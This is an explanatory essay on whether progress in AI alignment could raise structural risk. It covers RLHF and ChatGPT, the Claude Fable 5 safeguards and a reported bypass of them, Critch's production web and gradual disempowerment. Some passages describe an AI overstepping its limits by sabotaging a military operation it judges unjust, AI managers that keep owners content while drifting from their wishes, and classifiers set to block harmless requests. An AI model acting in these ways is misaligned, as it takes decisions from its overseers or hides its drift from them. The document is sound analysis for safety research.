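# Could progress in AI alignment increase structural AI risk?

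## How could making AI safer make the world less safe?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as some person or group wants. Much of it grew out of the worry that a very capable system might pursue goals nobody meant to give it and resist correction. The leading AI companies now run alignment teams, and governments and charities fund similar work outside the companies. Most people in the field assume that progress in alignment makes the world safer. A smaller group has asked whether it also changes how companies, armies and governments behave, and whether that change could offset some or all of the gain in safety.

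They worry mainly about structural risk, which arises from how AI changes incentives, competition and the balance of power, even if no system malfunctions and nobody intends a catastrophe.

### What counts as an aligned AI

Paul Christiano developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he defined alignment, or more exactly intent alignment, as an AI "trying to do what you want it to do". An AI that misunderstands a request and books the wrong flight can still be aligned in this sense, because it was trying to do what the user wanted.

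The definition leaves open whether "you" are the AI's designer or its user. The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, write "designers/users" without choosing between them. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, choose the developer, because companies that offer chatbots to the public generally limit what the chatbot will do for a customer. They illustrate the difference with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which had been trained only to be as helpful as possible to its user. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field, with names and reasons. This version served its user faithfully but would have embarrassed OpenAI, which then trained the model further to make it less harmful. Nobody suggests that OpenAI ever meant to release the early version.

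An intent-aligned AI, or "obedient AI" for short, reliably tries to do what its operator wants, whatever that is. A value-aligned AI instead acts on broadly good values, so it may refuse its operator.

MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, give the example of a general who is planning a coup while overseeing the build-up of a new regiment. He instructs the AI managing the project to make the regiment loyal to him alone and capable of breaking the law. If both work as intended, an obedient AI draws up the plan, while a value-aligned AI recognizes its purpose, refuses, and reports him.

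MacAskill and Davidson decline to say that value alignment, which they call moral alignment, is simply the better kind. Another of their scenarios suggests why. An AI of exemplary character, deployed across the armed forces, judges an operation unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses the AI's developer of building an ideological weapon, and a competitor's model that just follows instructions replaces the AI.

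Developers can also aim for a mixture. Anthropic trains its Claude models to have the values and behaviour described in its document *Claude's Constitution* (2026). One passage, quoted in the California Law Review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, is close to the case of the general: Claude should refuse to help anyone "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". Anthropic concedes that training may not always produce the intended behaviour. Still, "alignment" without a qualifier usually means intent alignment, and most arguments about side effects concern obedient AI.

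### Accidents, misuse and structure

For some years, people divided the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Misuse means using AI to do harm, for instance by faking a politician's voice or fitting a drone with explosives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories draw attention to the last link in the causal chain, the careless engineer or the malicious user. They proposed a third, structural perspective to cover how a technology shapes the situation people have to act in.

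Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the First World War, which, on one prominent reading, the European railways helped to bring about. Mobilising an army by rail depended on interlocking timetables, so a government had to decide quickly and commit everything or nothing. Leaders who believed they were defending their countries therefore had reason to move early, before they knew what the other side would do. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the example only has to show that such a cause is possible. They compare the situation to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

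Their most developed AI example is nuclear deterrence, which rests on each side's ability to hit back after a first strike. AI might help a state track submarines and missiles that used to be safe from attack. A rival that feared for its weapons would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, and the war that followed might not involve AI. Better alignment would not prevent this. If anything, the scenario depends on alignment, because the rival would worry much less about a tracking system that its operators could not rely on.

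Commercial incentives can also lead developers to disable safety features that an AI system already has. In early 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Uber's engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

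Many real disasters result from both bad incentives and incompetence, and sometimes from malice too. The three categories are therefore more useful as a list of causes to look for than as a way to classify events.

Alignment research mostly aims to reduce misalignment risk, the risk of accidents in which an AI pursues goals that its developers and operators did not intend. Guest and colleagues point out that alignment research can also reduce misuse by customers, since an AI that follows its developer's wishes will refuse to help with a bioweapon. They do not cover structural risk, though they expect many of the problems they describe to apply there too.

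### Direct and induced effects

The direct effect of better alignment is the change in risk that would result if everyone kept building and using AI exactly as before. In practice, people respond to the improvement by releasing systems earlier, trusting them with more, or spending less on other precautions. The induced effect is the further change in risk that these responses cause. The economist Philip Trammell makes the same distinction in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), where he contrasts the safety of a system "holding usage fixed" with its safety once users have responded.

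A formula makes the division exact. Let R be the risk of catastrophe, s the quality of alignment, and u how widely and boldly people use AI, where u itself depends on s. Then

dR/ds = ∂R/∂s + (∂R/∂u) × (du/ds)

The term ∂R/∂s is the direct effect. The product after the plus sign is the induced effect, which is the risk that extra use adds multiplied by the extra use that better alignment causes.

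As a hypothetical example, suppose that each release of a powerful AI system carries an independent 2% chance of catastrophe, and that companies make ten releases in a decade. Suppose alignment research then halves the risk of each release.

| Risk per release | Releases in the decade | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 18.3% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.6% |
| 1% | 15 | 14.0% |
| 1% | 20 | 18.2% |
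| 1% | 30 | 26.0% |

The direct effect of the research is to lower the risk from 18.3% to 9.6%. If companies respond to the lower risk with fifteen releases instead of ten, about half of that reduction disappears. With twenty releases, almost all of it disappears, and with thirty, the risk is higher than before the research. Economists use the term "risk compensation" for people taking more risk because an activity has become safer, as a driver might go faster in a car with better brakes.

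Both camps mostly agree that the direct effect of intent alignment is good. However, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that an operator cannot use a very powerful AI to set up a dictatorship unless the AI does what the operator wants. Better alignment therefore raises the chance of success for an operator who would have tried anyway, even if AI is used no more than before. So the direct effect includes both less misalignment and a greater danger from some owners. Guest and colleagues call the second part the "bad principal problem", where the principal is whoever the AI is aligned with.

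The main dispute is about the direction as well as the size of the induced effect. People could respond to better alignment by becoming more careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms. A low risk of disaster leads the firms to race forever, which fits the pessimists' fear, but faster progress in safety makes it easier for them to hold their pace to what is safe. Whether an advance in alignment encourages racing may therefore depend on whether it lowers the risk of disaster or speeds up progress in safety.

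### Four routes from safer AI to a more dangerous world

People who expect better alignment to cause harm indirectly have proposed four ways this could happen. The simplest is that well-behaved AI is easier to sell, so better alignment may bring powerful systems to market sooner and attract money for the next ones. People may also let AI take over decisions and actions that they used to take or check themselves. Each handover may look sensible, but together they may leave people with little control. Obedient AI may also strengthen whoever gives it orders, such as a company, an army or a would-be dictator, and push their rivals to catch up. Finally, respected safety work may make a racing company more credible, reassuring employees, customers and regulators who might otherwise have slowed it down.

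Some of these routes can increase risk even if alignment research does little to make AI safer. A company can gain credibility from research that achieves very little, and people may delegate to a system that only appears reliable. A would-be dictator, however, needs an AI that actually obeys.

### Who makes the argument, and the usual reply

The researcher Gavin Leech proposed a premortem on alignment work, in which people imagine that a project has already failed and then look for the reasons. He asked about work that actively increases the risk of existential catastrophe, setting aside the trivial complaint that mediocre projects take money from good ones. He suggested interviewing alignment projects in confidence and publishing only a few facts about each: whether it had a process for managing accidental harm, whether an outsider had vetted that process, whether the project had ever curtailed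 work as a result and, if so, whether dangerous capabilities were the reason, and whether the interviewers thought the project did more good than harm. The report would also record refusals to take part. Leech worried that staff would tend to give rosy answers and that a clumsy critique could make people unfairly cynical about good work.

Others have described specific ways this could happen. Andrew Critch assessed how much various areas of AI research would help reduce existential risk. He expected progress in at least one area, the robustness of AI in unfamiliar conditions, mainly to speed up deployment. Guest and colleagues described a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough that its developer wants to release it but still too dangerous for everyone else. Trammell worked out when risk compensation would be large, but did not claim that it is large for AI. Michael Nielsen (2025)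 argued in *ASI existential risk* that alignment work makes artificial superintelligence commercially viable and so speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

Few people who raise this concern want alignment research to stop. Guest and colleagues call it "extremely valuable" and expect that funders can manage the problems, and Nielsen rejects the suggestion that he would leave AI unaligned. Stephen Casper, however, told Liron Shapira in an interview that he would prefer less alignment research. He worries more about a handful of companies wielding extremely powerful AI than about a rogue superintelligence.

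One common reply is that a misaligned AI capable of overpowering humanity is worse than anything an obedient one might lead to, so the side effects of alignment work can never outweigh its benefit. Another is that developers are already going as fast as they can, so better alignment can't make them less cautious. When a reader of Trammell's essay raised this second objection, Trammell largely agreed that safety concerns were not holding developers back much at the time. He expected that to change once a system could offer enormous benefits at a large risk, because developers would then have a reason to hold back, and safety research could remove it.

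## Does better alignment bring AI to market sooner?

Even a developer in a hurry will struggle to sell an AI system that ignores its users' instructions or insults their customers. Alignment research can fix these problems. Once the system sells, the developer spends part of the revenue on training a stronger one, and the sales prompt investors and competitors to put in money too. The stronger system may misbehave in new ways, so the developer needs more alignment research before selling it, and the cycle repeats. On this argument, the harm is that very capable AI arrives earlier, when governments and safety researchers have had less time to prepare.

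The argument only works if unreliability is what holds sales back. The size of the effect also depends on how soon somebody else would have fixed the problem. If companies would have invented the same technique a month later, the alignment researchers who invented it first brought its effects forward by only a month.

### The house-cleaning robot

In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, a researcher, illustrated the first step with a robot that cleans houses. An engineer could reward the robot for reducing dust, but a robot trained only on that reward might break a vase while cleaning. The robot also can't learn by imitation, because nobody has enough recordings of people cleaning. To build a good cleaning robot, the engineer probably needs better ways to teach a machine what people want, which is what alignment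 researchers work on.

Garfinkel thought it more natural to expect no capable cleaning robots until alignment techniques exist, because nobody would want to deploy a machine that doesn't even seem to be trying to clean. Someone who fears misaligned AI might instead expect engineers to proceed without them and build powerful robots that minimise dust destructively. Garfinkel found his view reassuring because companies have no product until they solve the problem, which gives them a strong financial reason to solve it.

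Gavin Leech, who proposed the premortem on alignment work, saw that the same facts could be a liability. Techniques that are good enough for a weak system let a company earn money from it, and the company can reinvest that money in stronger systems that the techniques can't handle. Garfinkel's obstacle will stop those systems only if buyers can see the fault. Buyers won't want a robot that breaks vases, but they will probably buy a system that behaves well in every trial and fails disastrously in some rare situation.

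### From human feedback to ChatGPT

The main historical case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method Christiano developed. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that it was practical, because more ambitious alignment methods would need the same machinery. A team at OpenAI under Geoffrey Irving finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. Christiano then took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for commercial use, and some of his colleagues began building it into products.

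OpenAI's language model at the time, GPT-3, had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. In one example OpenAI's researchers picked to illustrate the difference, the prompt is a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments instead of a story.

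Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they fixed much of this. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate some 13,000 examples. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to train a separate reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

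The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 85% of the time. Both models had 175 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. When the researchers put examples of good answers in GPT-3's prompt, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

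For these users, human feedback improved the model more than a hundredfold increase in size did. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power and data used in the original training. It describes the process as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to draw out. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for outside developers in January 2022, the first time it had used its alignment research in a product.

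OpenAI's researchers had a safety reason for wanting RLHF to succeed commercially, since an alignment method only protects people if developers use it. RLHF at first made the model worse at some standard language tasks, which they called an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high tax would push people towards more capable but unaligned models, so they mixed some of the original training data back in and recovered most of the loss. But a method with a low alignment tax, or one that improves the product as RLHF did, also gives a company more to sell.

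ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI had trained it with RLHF and offered it free through a simple chat window. Reuters reported a UBS estimate that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which would make it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Google and Microsoft began to compete over chatbots, and investment surged. Nielsen thinks RLHF played a crucial part in this, because earlier chatbots had often been offensive, while ChatGPT was polite enough for users, governments and the press to accept.

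### Christiano's estimate and his critics

In his January 2023 essay, published soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his work on RLHF. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and developers had other ways to fix obvious faults. He also expected safety researchers in general to speed up AI progress only a little, because they are few and are not trying to speed it up.

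In a footnote he added much later, Christiano guessed that his combined work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He called these wild guesses. He acknowledged that this is in some sense a large effect for one person, and placed himself among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not in the top ten.

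He thought the work was worth doing despite this drawback. Researchers learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by speculating. Some proposals for supervising AI that is more capable than its overseers also use the same components as RLHF. One such proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge.

Christiano also doubted that avoiding RLHF would have gained much useful time. He thought people would have kept underestimating language models, and spending would have jumped once they noticed their mistake. He preferred spending to rise early because he expected most of the effective safety work to happen on systems that are close to being dangerous. He likened slowing AI by keeping it less useful to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

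One reader objected that it would be even better if people collectively decided not to rush, and that more advanced AI would help reckless people as well as alignment researchers. Christiano's argument assumes that the extra spending would happen sooner or later. If a delay gave governments time to agree on limits, some of that spending might never happen.

During the discussion, Christiano also conceded that he had expected the more ambitious methods to start working on fairly small language models, and was wrong about the size by a factor of about a hundred. Alignment researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on approaches that suited smaller models. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work. It implies that having RLHF early was less beneficial, regardless of any harm it did.

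Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, was the sharpest critic in the discussion. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, and he attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so the extra $10 billion came to 2–5% of that, or roughly one to two and a half weeks of the industry's spending.

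Christiano accepted the percentage once he saw how broadly Habryka was counting. Without ChatGPT's release, Christiano estimated, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka's estimate was closer to eight to sixteen weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would speed up AGI three to five times as much as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building AGI. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race. He credited RLHF with at least half the effect, which would be at least four to eight weeks.

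The defender estimates the effect of the whole release at under a month, and the critic at two to four months. Both estimates are guesses from a comment thread, based on uncertain figures for a single year's spending. Both men also suspected that the number of companies ChatGPT had drawn into the field might matter more than any change in dates, and neither estimate accounts for that.

### Market-supplied safety

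Nielsen generalizes from the argument over RLHF. He expects more powerful systems to keep appearing, and better alignment techniques to keep making them acceptable to consumers, governments and the press, so that they become successful products. He calls alignment work "a form of market-supplied safety", because companies will pay for it to sell their systems. The market undersupplies other kinds of safety, such as stopping the spread of dangerous technologies that AI helps people invent, because nobody makes much money from them. As AI companies grow, the kind of safety they pay for comes to dominate the field, and people wrongly start to treat its size as a measure of its importance.

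In June 2025, after a friend asked for the best critiques of his argument, Nielsen added a postscript comparing alignment to arm strength in a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms help, but a swimmer who trains nothing else will eventually get slower. He also argued that safety depends on a system's surroundings as well as its design, just as safer matches alone can't protect a city from fire.

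The most serious objection Nielsen discussed came from his colleague Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes argued that if a single superintelligent AI came to dominate the world, everything would depend on what that AI wanted, so alignment would be the goal after all. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and one that the market would supply. He thought alignment work had probably brought such a world closer in time while making a single winner less likely. He admitted that the question was very complicated and that he desperately hoped he was wrong.

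Nielsen's postscript does not resolve a problem in his argument. If companies will always pay for enough alignment research, then one more alignment researcher changes very little and can hardly speed up AI. If that researcher does speed it up, companies were not getting enough alignment without them, so their work also makes AI safer. Nielsen could reply that the field as a whole speeds up AI, and that an individual researcher's mistake is to do work somebody else would have done. But wasting talent is a much milder charge than his statement that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made a disaster like human extinction more likely.

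A reader had made a similar argument to Christiano, that RLHF research was either pointless, because others would have done it, or harmful, because they would not have. Christiano answered that most work in science and engineering matters because it makes things happen sooner or differently. This applies to the harm as well as the benefit, so AI arriving a few days or weeks sooner has to be weighed against whatever safety researchers gained by having the method early.

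### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

In a more recent case, safeguards were a condition of release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not offer it to the public. It gave access to a small group of partners, later expanded to several hundred organisations, mostly infrastructure operators, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a model of the same class "that we've made safe for general use". Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

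Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams. They trained the model to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block anything that looks like an attempted cyberattack. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, knowing this would annoy customers, so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. When the classifiers block a request, an older and weaker model answers instead, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported.

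Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationalities quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

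Twice in one month, then, Anthropic put a powerful model on the market after improving its safeguards. This is good evidence that safety work can determine when a product goes on sale, but weaker evidence about how long the public would otherwise have waited. Anthropic was also preparing for a possible stock market listing, and if the safeguards had fallen short, it might have released a weaker model or accepted more risk.

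The case also provides little evidence about intent alignment. Anthropic's main worry was that Fable would do what a criminal asked. OpenAI had warned in 2022 that training a model to follow instructions might make it easier to misuse, and four years later misuse was the obstacle. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it to trusted partners for defensive work. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the classifiers as a feature of Fable 5 only. Anthropic seems to have worried more about who would use the model than about what it might do on its own.

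Training a model to refuse criminals counts as aligning it with its developer. But the classifiers are separate systems and could work whatever the model's goals. A critic of alignment research who cites Fable is therefore criticising a wider category of safety work, which includes filters, monitoring and customer checks.

### Would companies have done it anyway?

Others were already working on substitutes for RLHF. Researchers elsewhere had used human feedback to train systems for dialogue and translation. In 2021 two other groups released FLAN and T0, methods of training language models to follow instructions using public collections of language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on each collection and found that their contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Companies without RLHF would still have had a product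 to sell, though a worse one.

The closest substitute was the first step of OpenAI's method, in which the model only imitates good answers. Raters clearly preferred InstructGPT, choosing its answers over this version's about 73% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how much better the answers were or how many customers would have cared. Christiano thought a chatbot trained only on good dialogues would have made much the same impression as ChatGPT. He credited ChatGPT's success to its conversational format, easy access, and a public that had not noticed how far language models had come.

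Habryka found contrary evidence in Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft launched in its Bing search engine in early 2023 and that soon became notorious for its aggression towards users. Another commentator had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, RLHF determined whether a company could sell its chatbot. Other readers replied that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. One of them suggested that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent terrible ones, which matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to launch a product. If that is right, average preference scores understate how much RLHF did to bring chatbots to market.

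Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about who else would have developed RLHF. Habryka pointed out that by the time of ChatGPT, the only other leading laboratory to have set it up was Anthropic, whose founders came largely from OpenAI. Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was concerned about safety and might have held back if Christiano had warned him that RLHF would speed up commercial use.

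Nobody can say with confidence how long it would have taken to find something comparable. A delay of a year or two seems more plausible than a decade, since weaker substitutes existed in 2021 and the commercial reward was large. This would have delayed AGI by less time, because companies would have kept building larger models and better chips in the meantime.

The gap is probably shorter today for techniques a company needs to sell a finished model. Anthropic was able to double its safeguards team within a month because it had a valuable product waiting to be released. An outside researcher working on the same problem may bring the release forward by weeks, and adds correspondingly little safety beyond what the company would have achieved itself. Research that runs years ahead of commercial demand, as RLHF did in 2017, can bring releases forward by more. Research on rare failures that customers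 never see doesn't remove an obstacle to sales unless a company or government requires it before release.

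## Do people hand over more when AI does as it is told?

People who buy an AI system still have to decide how closely to supervise it. Most people delegate more to a system that has worked well for them, much as a manager stops reading every letter a good assistant sends. The worry is that many such choices, each sensible for the person making it, could leave people collectively unable to change course.

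### Why people stop checking

Checking an AI's work takes time, so it is worth doing only if it prevents enough damage. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser, makes a mistake in 2% of its actions, and each mistake costs its user $100. A check takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time and catches half of the mistakes. Checking an action therefore saves 2% × 50% × $100, or $1 on average, which is more than the check costs. If better alignment cuts the error rate to 0.5%, a check saves only 25 cents, which is less than it costs, so a sensible user stops checking.

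The user is better off, because mistakes that slip through now cost 50 cents per action instead of $1 and the user no longer spends time on checks. But the damage has fallen only by half, even though the agent makes a quarter as many mistakes. If the user also gives the agent three times as much to do, the total damage rises.

This calculation leaves out harm to anyone other than the user. It also treats each action separately, although a company that stops checking for several years may lose the staff who knew how to do the work. Competition adds to the pressure to hand over decisions, because a company that keeps people involved is slower than rivals that don't. Its managers might prefer that every company keep people in charge, but they can't bring that about by doing so only at their own.

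### The production web

Andrew Critch imagined where this could lead in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing companies use it to build "management assistants", software that studies a firm's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly every industry automates management, sometimes up to the chief executive.

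The most automated firms close deals fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing eventually form a network called the production web, which needs nothing from outside companies. One firm in the network develops an engineering version of the software that can improve the management version. Within a few years software and robots have replaced almost all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

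People have little reason to object, because the web sells them plenty of goods at very low prices. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Even worried board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Courts can do little under competition law, which is based on harm to consumers, because consumers are doing well. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the web for their basic needs and its facilities are too well defended to shut down. The firms gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

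Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, coding assistants replace engineers before anything replaces managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Countries with looser rules attract the automated firms and boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when somebody interferes with one part of it, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who performs which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and whoever is in front leads the way. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

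In the production web, competition keeps the process going because slower ways of working lose out, regardless of which jobs software takes over first. Critch concluded that correcting one AI system or one company might not be enough. He wanted AI systems to have strong preferences against pushing humans aside, and he also wanted people to reduce the competitive pressure.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts something like the middle of this story: some institutions will become mixtures of people and AI, while others, where agents outcompete people on speed or cost, will have no people in them.

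### Are the firms simply misaligned?

In the discussion of Critch's essay, Christiano objected that the story describes ordinary misalignment. He argued that a firm whose AI managers did what its shareholders wanted would also automate, trade quickly and produce as efficiently as it could, but would then use the proceeds to provide what its shareholders need, including food and air. Competition explains why firms produce and invest so much, but not why their owners never enjoy the returns. Christiano asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't tell the board where things were heading. He also asked why machines that could keep factories supplied with electricity wouldn't put the same effort into keeping their owners alive.

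Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. An AI that acts as its owner would wish in 99.99% of its decisions sounds well aligned, but it has practically no chance of getting a million independent decisions all right. He imagined company boards that at first meet regularly with their AI chief executives to correct them. The meetings slow each company down, so its board tells the AI to carry on without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift away from what the board wants, but the board accepts this to keep up with competitors. Every board wishes the others would keep their meetings, but they fail to agree on this, partly because of antitrust law. The companies serve people less and less, even though each AI follows its instructions.

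Christiano did not accept that these systems were aligned. He considered them a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent, because they keep their owners content from day to day while moving further from what the owners really want.

Christiano also doubted that competition would force companies to neglect people, because looking after people costs so little. Suppose one owner reinvests 95% of their income while everyone else reinvests 99%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this owner's share of it would have fallen by about half. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the reinvestment rate, the owner's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, and the share falls by only roughly a third, which is far less than taxes and wars move.

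Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny. He worried more about the early years, when a more ruthless business culture might come to dominate a country before its leaders saw any need to negotiate with other countries. Another participant thought honest AI advisers would prevent this. A few leading powers account for a large share of the world's economy and an even larger share of its AI industry, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries over threats much smaller than extinction. If their advisers told them what was coming, they would have the motive and the power to stop it. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would give up control step by step until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

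This dispute is partly about what counts as aligned. If alignment means trying to do what the owner wants, Christiano is right about how the story ends, because no owner wants to suffocate. The early steps don't depend on the definition, since a board can knowingly give up control of an AI that has done nothing wrong. We don't yet know how much speed a company would gain by dropping its checks, or whether companies or governments could agree to keep them.

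Better alignment could raise or lower the risk here. A board does no harm by cancelling its meetings if the AI stays faithful without supervision, and it will keep meeting if the AI is obviously unfaithful. The worst case lies between the two, where the AI is good enough that boards cancel the meetings but still needs supervision. This resembles the "dangerous valley" of Guest and colleagues, which concerns release rather than supervision.

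### Institutions that no longer need people

Critch's firms end up working against their owners, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if each AI system did what its operator asked. The paper uses "alignment" for the degree to which any system, including an economy or a government, satisfies what people want. People keep institutions aligned partly on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they can't run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think most people underestimate how much this dependence matters, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

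Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. A person can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and because somebody pays that person to work too. If AI replaced most labour, most money would no longer go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want.

Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the spread of public education and political rights to this need. They compare a future state funded by AI profits to today's "rentier states", which live off oil or similar revenues and can be less attentive to their citizens. Even a dictator needs police officers, and they might refuse an order. But the argument applies even if nobody is planning to seize power.

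Something similar may apply to culture. Communities that adopted very destructive ideas tended to fail, and the ideas disappeared with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss most of what people read could keep such ideas in circulation even without a healthy community to sustain them.

Governments could make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. In their milder scenario, people stay rich but have little say in how the economy develops. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

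A government can't replace its officials with AI that ignores instructions, so better alignment makes replacing them more feasible. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI officials, if people can control them, would not take bribes, build up their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience. This would make them attractive to a state, but they would also have to be able to do the job.

One reply is that people who lose their wages will still have votes, savings and shares. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Its example shows that a state with strong institutions doesn't have to neglect its citizens when it can live without income tax. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and its army, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that states could stop needing their citizens' work as well as their taxes.

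Another reply, which extends the argument about honest advisers, is that if everyone had an AI that told them the truth and pursued their interests, people would see their influence declining and could organise to keep it. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody would notice, but a weaker one to the claim that people would lose their leverage. Workers no employer needs can't gain much by threatening to strike, however good their advice is, so people would have to act while governments and companies still needed them.

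*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That is a strong assumption, because large numbers of unemployed voters could well demand limits on AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion against such limits. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of power, but they propose ways to detect it, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

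### How much people already delegate

The best data on delegation come from programming, which is also where Critch's second version of the story begins. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, used to ask users to approve each action by default, but they could turn approvals off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

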